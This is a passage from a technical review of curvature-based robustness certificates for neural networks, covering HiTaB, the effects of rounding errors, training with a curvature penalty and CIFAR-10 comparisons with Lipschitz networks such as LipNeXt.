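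Sharifi and Fazlyab tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables (three for position and three for velocity) and a small tanh controller. At a tolerance of 0.01, a method using only Lipschitz constants needed 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds. The curvature method needed 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds, even though the Lipschitz-only method used constants from LipSDP, the slower but more accurate estimator. When the curvature method also used LipSDP constants, its time fell to 181 seconds.

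Depth seriously limits the curvature method. On randomly initialised tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers, it took 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds respectively, while a competing polynomial-based method never took more than 0.17 seconds. Sharifi and Fazlyab present the long running times as a trade-off for tight enclosures.

### Adding the second derivatives

Entesari and Fazlyab extended the approach in HiTaB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds), which they published at a conference on learning and control in June 2026. HiTaB also evaluates the Hessian at the centre of the region and bounds how fast the Hessian can change. Let $T$ be the Lipschitz constant of the Hessian and $\lambda_+$ the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the centre, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. HiTaB computes three upper bounds on how far the output can rise within a distance $\varepsilon$:

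$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Lipschitz:}\quad & L\varepsilon \\
\text{Curvature:}\quad & g\varepsilon + \tfrac12 C\varepsilon^2 \\
\text{Hessian:}\quad & g\varepsilon + \tfrac12\lambda_+\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac16 T\varepsilon^3
\end{aligned}$$

The curvature bound is at least as tight as the Lipschitz bound when $\varepsilon \le 2(L-g)/C$. The Hessian bound is at least as tight as the curvature bound when $\varepsilon \le 3(C-\lambda_+)/T$. HiTaB uses the smallest of the three bounds.

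In the earlier example, with $L = 4$, $g = 1$ and $C = 2$, suppose $\lambda_+ = 0.5$ and $T = 3$. At a distance of 0.5, the three bounds on the rise are 2, 0.75 and 0.625. For a margin of 2, the Hessian bound would increase the certified radius from 1.0 to about 1.08.

Entesari and Fazlyab obtain $T$ with another layer-by-layer rule, which multiplies one term by the cube of the Lipschitz constant of the preceding layers. A loose estimate of that constant therefore adds more error than in the curvature recursion, which squares it. The rule also requires activations whose second derivative changes at a limited rate. This excludes ELU, which the curvature certificate can handle when $\alpha = 1$.

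They tested HiTaB on the same quadrotor problem. The controller had six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 tanh units and three outputs, for about 1,400 parameters. They bounded the drone's possible states over ten steps, or one second of flight, and compared HiTaB with Sharifi and Fazlyab's curvature method. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Time (seconds) |
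|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Curvature method | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | HiTaB | 119,700 | 109 |
| 0.001 | Curvature method | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | HiTaB | 434,800 | 531 |

At the looser tolerance, HiTaB cut branches by a factor of 7.6 and time by a factor of about 3. At the stricter tolerance, it still cut branches by a factor of 3.7, but each branch took about 3.6 times as long, which cancelled almost all the gain. The remaining 24-second difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The reduction in branches was also smaller at the stricter tolerance, even though the Hessian bound should be most useful in small regions.

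The test compared HiTaB only with the curvature method, and both used LipLT constants. In Sharifi and Fazlyab's experiments, LipSDP constants had already halved the curvature method's time at the looser tolerance, so the test doesn't show how much HiTaB would gain over a better-tuned version of that method. Entesari and Fazlyab ran HiTaB on a CPU and expect that a GPU could make it much faster.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, used the same three levels of bound to verify neural Lyapunov functions. These are energy-like quantities whose steady decrease proves that a controlled system settles down. The function must be positive away from the target state. For a four-layer network and a cart balancing a pole, their method checked this condition in 0.51 seconds on a graphics processor. The established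 verifier α,β-CROWN took 7.7 seconds, and the solver dReal had not finished after an hour on a CPU. Their networks had built-in Lipschitz limits, which keep the higher-order bounds small.

Their analysis also shows why branch and bound is confined to systems with few inputs. With $n$ inputs and a tolerance $\tau$, their worst-case limit on the number of regions grows like $\tau^{-n}$ for Lipschitz bounds and $\tau^{-n/2}$ for curvature bounds. With six inputs, making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the limit by a million for Lipschitz bounds and by a thousand for curvature bounds. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs. Wei and colleagues needed 9.5 hours to verify that the Lyapunov function decreases for a robot arm with only eight state variables.

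### Rounding errors

All these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed that rounding can make a Lipschitz certificate false. The certifier had a formally verified implementation and calculated exactly, but Murray still found pairs of inputs within the certified distance of each other that the network classified differently when run in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A Lipschitz constant cannot account for this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

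For normally trained networks, the practical risk appears small. Murray's counterexamples had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and a search at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST digits, found none. The risk is greater when an attacker controls the weights. Murray added a huge constant to the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, which greatly magnified the rounding errors but left the Lipschitz constants unchanged. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within that distance that the network classified differently.

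Murray does not discuss curvature certificates, but the same concern applies to them because they also assume exact arithmetic. Rounded outputs obey neither a quadratic bound nor a Lipschitz bound. Murray's weight-tampering trick relies on constants added inside the network, which do not appear in the global curvature bound either. A curvature certificate that is larger than the Lipschitz certificate also leaves less unused margin to absorb rounding. When $C$ is very small, the radius formula in Proposition 2.1 magnifies rounding errors because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Writing it as $2m/(g+\sqrt{g^2+2Cm})$ avoids the subtraction.

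Murray bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius and requires that much extra margin. The same approach should work for curvature certificates if it also accounts for rounding in the computed gradient. But Murray's theory covers only activations that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, which excludes tanh and sigmoid. Murray expects that covering them would add another term to the error bound. Until someone works out that term, this protection is not available for smooth networks, the only ones to which curvature certificates apply.

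## Training for low curvature, and the results

A network trained only for accuracy usually has a curvature bound too large to give a useful certificate. Entesari and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that favours low curvature. Singla and Feizi, and Srinivas and colleagues, had already done this with other measures of curvature.

### Two training objectives

The more direct objective rewards a large certified radius at each training image:

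$$\text{CE}(x,y) + \lambda\, g(\varepsilon_1(x)).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, $\varepsilon_1(x)$ is the radius given by the curvature certificate, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The function $g$ decreases as the radius grows. With $g(z) = e^{-z}$, for example, enlarging a small radius lowers the loss more than enlarging a large one by the same amount. The second term applies only to images that the network classifies correctly, since the others have no certified radius.

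An explicit formula for the radius makes this loss differentiable, but the computation is heavy. It needs a gradient for every rival class of every image, and training must then differentiate through those gradients. The experiments use a cheaper objective:

$$\text{CE}(x,y) + \lambda\, C,$$

where $C$ is Algorithm 1's bound on the curvature of the whole network. One calculation of $C$ serves a whole batch of images.

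The objective that penalizes $C$ takes less compute, but the network could lower the penalty without becoming more robust. For example, halving every score halves $C$, but it also halves the margins and gradients, so no certified radius changes. Cross-entropy works against this because it rewards large margins. The direct objective does not have this problem because rescaling the scores leaves $\varepsilon_1$ unchanged.

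The penalty also reduces more than curvature. In the recursion behind Algorithm 1, the Lipschitz constants of the other layers multiply each layer's own curvature, so training can lower $C$ by making the network less steep. Using 1-Lipschitz layers removes this option. Every Lipschitz constant in the recursion can then be set to 1, which leaves $C_{k+1} = c_k + C_k$, and the bound for $K$ layers becomes a plain sum:

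$$C = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{K-1}.$$

The program no longer has to bound the Lipschitz constants of partial networks, which is the slowest part of the calculation.

For this version Entesari and colleagues use SLL, an existing type of 1-Lipschitz layer:

$$h(x) = x - 2WD^{-1}\,\Phi(W^\top x + b).$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ is computed from $W$ and is large enough that $WD^{-1}W^\top$ has no eigenvalue above 1. If the activation's slope stays between 0 and 1, the layer's Jacobian is the identity minus twice a matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot enlarge a change to its input.

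### Setting the weight of the penalty

A heavier penalty gives lower curvature but a less accurate network. Instead of fixing $\lambda$, Entesari and colleagues choose a training accuracy of 60% and adjust $\lambda$ after each batch to hold it there:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{\lambda + 0.05\,(A - 0.6),\; 0.01\},$$

where $A$ is a moving average of the training accuracy. (The paper prints "min" in place of "max", but it calls 0.01 the smallest allowed weight, and "min" would make it the largest.) If the accuracy is 70%, $\lambda$ rises by 0.005 per batch, or by about 1 in a full pass through the CIFAR-10 training images. If the accuracy drops below 60%, $\lambda$ falls until it reaches its floor.

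The rule trades any accuracy above 60% for lower curvature. Entesari and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results only for this target, so it is unclear how much certified accuracy a network would lose if the target were, say, 70%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main baseline is CRM (certified radius maximization), the training method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced with LipLT. Its objective resembles the direct objective above but uses the Lipschitz certificate instead of the curvature certificate. It also replaces the minimum over rival classes with a smooth approximation that depends on all of them and never exceeds the true minimum.

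The experiment covers three small networks. 6C2F has six convolutional and two fully connected layers, 6F has six fully connected layers, and Lip-3C1F has four SLL layers. Entesari and colleagues trained their networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results over two random seeds. All distances are Euclidean, and the three radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The figures are percentages of test images.

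| Network (parameters) | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6C2F (0.7 million) | Standard | 79.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CRM | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| | Curvature penalty | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| 6F (4 million) | Standard | 61.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CRM | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
| | Curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |
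| Lip-3C1F (1 million) | SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| | SLL and curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

On 6C2F and 6F, the curvature penalty gives higher certified accuracy than CRM at every radius, and slightly higher clean accuracy. At radius 36/255, it leads by 13 percentage points on 6C2F and 9 on 6F. At 108/255, its certified accuracy is more than double CRM's on both networks.

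The loss in clean accuracy depends on the network. The undefended 6C2F classifies 79.95% of images correctly, and training for certification lowers that by almost 19 points. 6F reaches only 61.89% undefended and loses nothing. It also has higher certified accuracy than 6C2F, by 12 points at the largest radius, although convolutional networks usually suit images better. The 60% target may be partly responsible, because it removes most of 6C2F's advantage in clean accuracy. 6C2F also has eight layers to 6F's six, and the curvature bound tends to loosen with depth.

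On the 1-Lipschitz network, the penalty raises certified accuracy by 1.6, 4.3 and 5.1 points at the three radii but lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Entesari and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between seeds, so the smallest gain could be partly chance. The gain at 108/255 is more substantial, because the share of correctly classified images that are also certified rises from 46% to 59%.

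Brau and colleagues note that raising the temperature, a number that divides the scores inside the loss, also increases certified accuracy at large radii and reduces clean accuracy. Entesari and colleagues used a single temperature, 0.25, so their results don't show whether the curvature penalty improves the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy or only gives a different balance between the two.

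### Where the gain over CRM comes from

The comparison with CRM changes both the training and the certificate. Computing both certificates for each trained network would separate their effects, but Entesari and colleagues published such a comparison only for the curvature-trained 6F network, where the curvature certificate was always larger.

Even there, the new certificate's share of the gain is unknown, because the paper gives the radii as histograms without the matching certified accuracies. The paper also does not report the curvature certificate on a network trained with CRM. On such a network, it might well be the smaller of the two certificates, since CRM does not directly limit curvature. The penalty makes 6C2F and 6F less steep as well as less curved, so some of the gain might remain even with a Lipschitz certificate.

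An example shows how low the 1-Lipschitz network's curvature must be for the new certificate to help. An image with a margin of 0.6 has a Lipschitz certificate of 0.42, or 108/255. Suppose the gradient of the logit gap has length 0.7, about half the maximum. By Proposition 2.2, the curvature certificate then exceeds 0.42 only if the gap's curvature constant is below about 3.4. A gap between two scores can have up to $\sqrt2$ times the curvature of the network, so the bounds for the four layers must average less than about 0.6.

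The CRM baseline raises a more serious doubt. In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues reported that a 6C2F network trained with CRM classified 74.82% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 64.16% at 36/255. The 2024 table lists only 58.57% and 36.25% for CRM on a network with the same name. The certified accuracy reported in 2023 is also almost 15 points higher than the curvature penalty's 49.53%.

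Entesari and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 2023 network used ReLU, which has no curvature constant, so they may have retrained CRM with a smooth activation to compare both methods on the same network. That would be a fair test for smooth networks. But someone who only wants a certified classifier can use ReLU, and the older method has the better published result at this radius.

### Comparison with current certified networks

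Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since risen well above these figures. LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is a 1-Lipschitz network whose weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. Training updates each matrix directly within the set of orthogonal matrices, and the network shifts image features sideways instead of using convolutions. The table compares LipNeXt and three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks from the same paper (AOL, a large SLL network and BRONet) with the best curvature-trained networks.

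| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6F, curvature penalty | 4 million | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| Lip-3C1F, SLL and curvature penalty | 1 million | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
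| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The networks in the table differ greatly in size. Even the smaller LipNeXt has 16 times as many parameters as 6F, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method. But size cannot explain all of the differences in results, since the 2023 CRM result also came from a small network.

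When Hu and colleagues added images from a generative model to the training set of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt, its certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced numerical precision, so the validity of the Lipschitz constant behind its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

The curvature certificate cannot be applied directly to LipNeXt, whose activation takes the absolute value of some units and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so it has no curvature constant. The activation's slope is always 1 or −1, which helps the network preserve distances and so keeps the Lipschitz bound tight. A smooth activation cannot have a slope that is always 1 or −1 unless it is a straight line, because its slope cannot jump between the two values. SLL layers accept smooth activations,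 so a large SLL network would be a more natural place to try the curvature penalty at scale.

Entesari and colleagues tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 pixels wide. Hu and colleagues have scaled Lipschitz certificates much further. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, their two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

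### Two later studies of curvature control

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, apply a curvature penalty to text classifiers. The attacker replaces words with near-synonyms, which changes the vectors of numbers that represent those words. For a change $\delta$, they bound the effect on output $i$ by

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

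Each $M_{ij}$ limits a first derivative and each $T_{ijk}$ a second derivative, over all inputs. Training penalises the sum of all these limits.

Including curvature does not improve this formula as a certificate. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second sum only makes it looser. The 2024 paper's certificate avoids this problem by starting from the actual gradient at the input.

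The penalty could still make a classifier harder to attack. Bouri and colleagues report that it improves certified robust accuracy by up to 23.4%, but their experiments measure accuracy under specific attacks and don't compute certificates. The largest gain is for a convolutional network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. Its accuracy under attack was 90.7% with the penalty and 67.3% with an earlier method that penalises only first derivatives. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 63.3% with the penalty and 72.8% with the earlier method.

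Even this gain may be an artefact of how the samples were counted. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack as a share of 1,000 samples that the model classified correctly beforehand. In their table, S-GBT mostly scores higher under attack than on clean text, but every rival method scores lower, as one would expect if the rivals' figures covered all samples. If the two were counted differently, S-GBT's 90.7% applies only to the 63.3% of samples it classified correctly beforehand. That is about 57% of all samples, which is below the 67.3% it is compared with.

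Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that image classifiers were most robust when their activations had intermediate curvature. They used adjustable versions of smooth activations such as softplus and varied the largest second derivative up to 50. They trained the networks on adversarial examples and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

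Robustness peaked when the activation function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This held for two network architectures, two datasets and three training methods. On CIFAR-10, the best activation gave 54.79% accuracy under attack, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 43.11% for ELU.

This does not necessarily count against low curvature, because training can change the weights to compensate for a sharper activation. Sharpening softplus from its usual 0.25 to 7 would multiply Algorithm 1's bound by 28 if the weights stayed the same. But making one of these activations ten times sharper is the same as multiplying its input by ten and dividing its output by ten, so every sharpness setting allows the same set of networks. The setting influences which network training finds, but it does not determine how curved that network is as a function of the image, which is what the 2024 paper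 bounds.

Yu and colleagues explain their result through a different curvature, that of the training loss as the weights change. Earlier work links a sharply curved loss to poorer performance on new data, and Yu and colleagues found that this curvature was lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. However, they measured it on networks trained without adversarial examples, so it supports their explanation only indirectly. They trained only one network per setting. Their robustness figures measure resistance to known attacks that can change each pixel by a limited amount, whereas the 2024 paper proves robustness within a radius measured in Euclidean distance.
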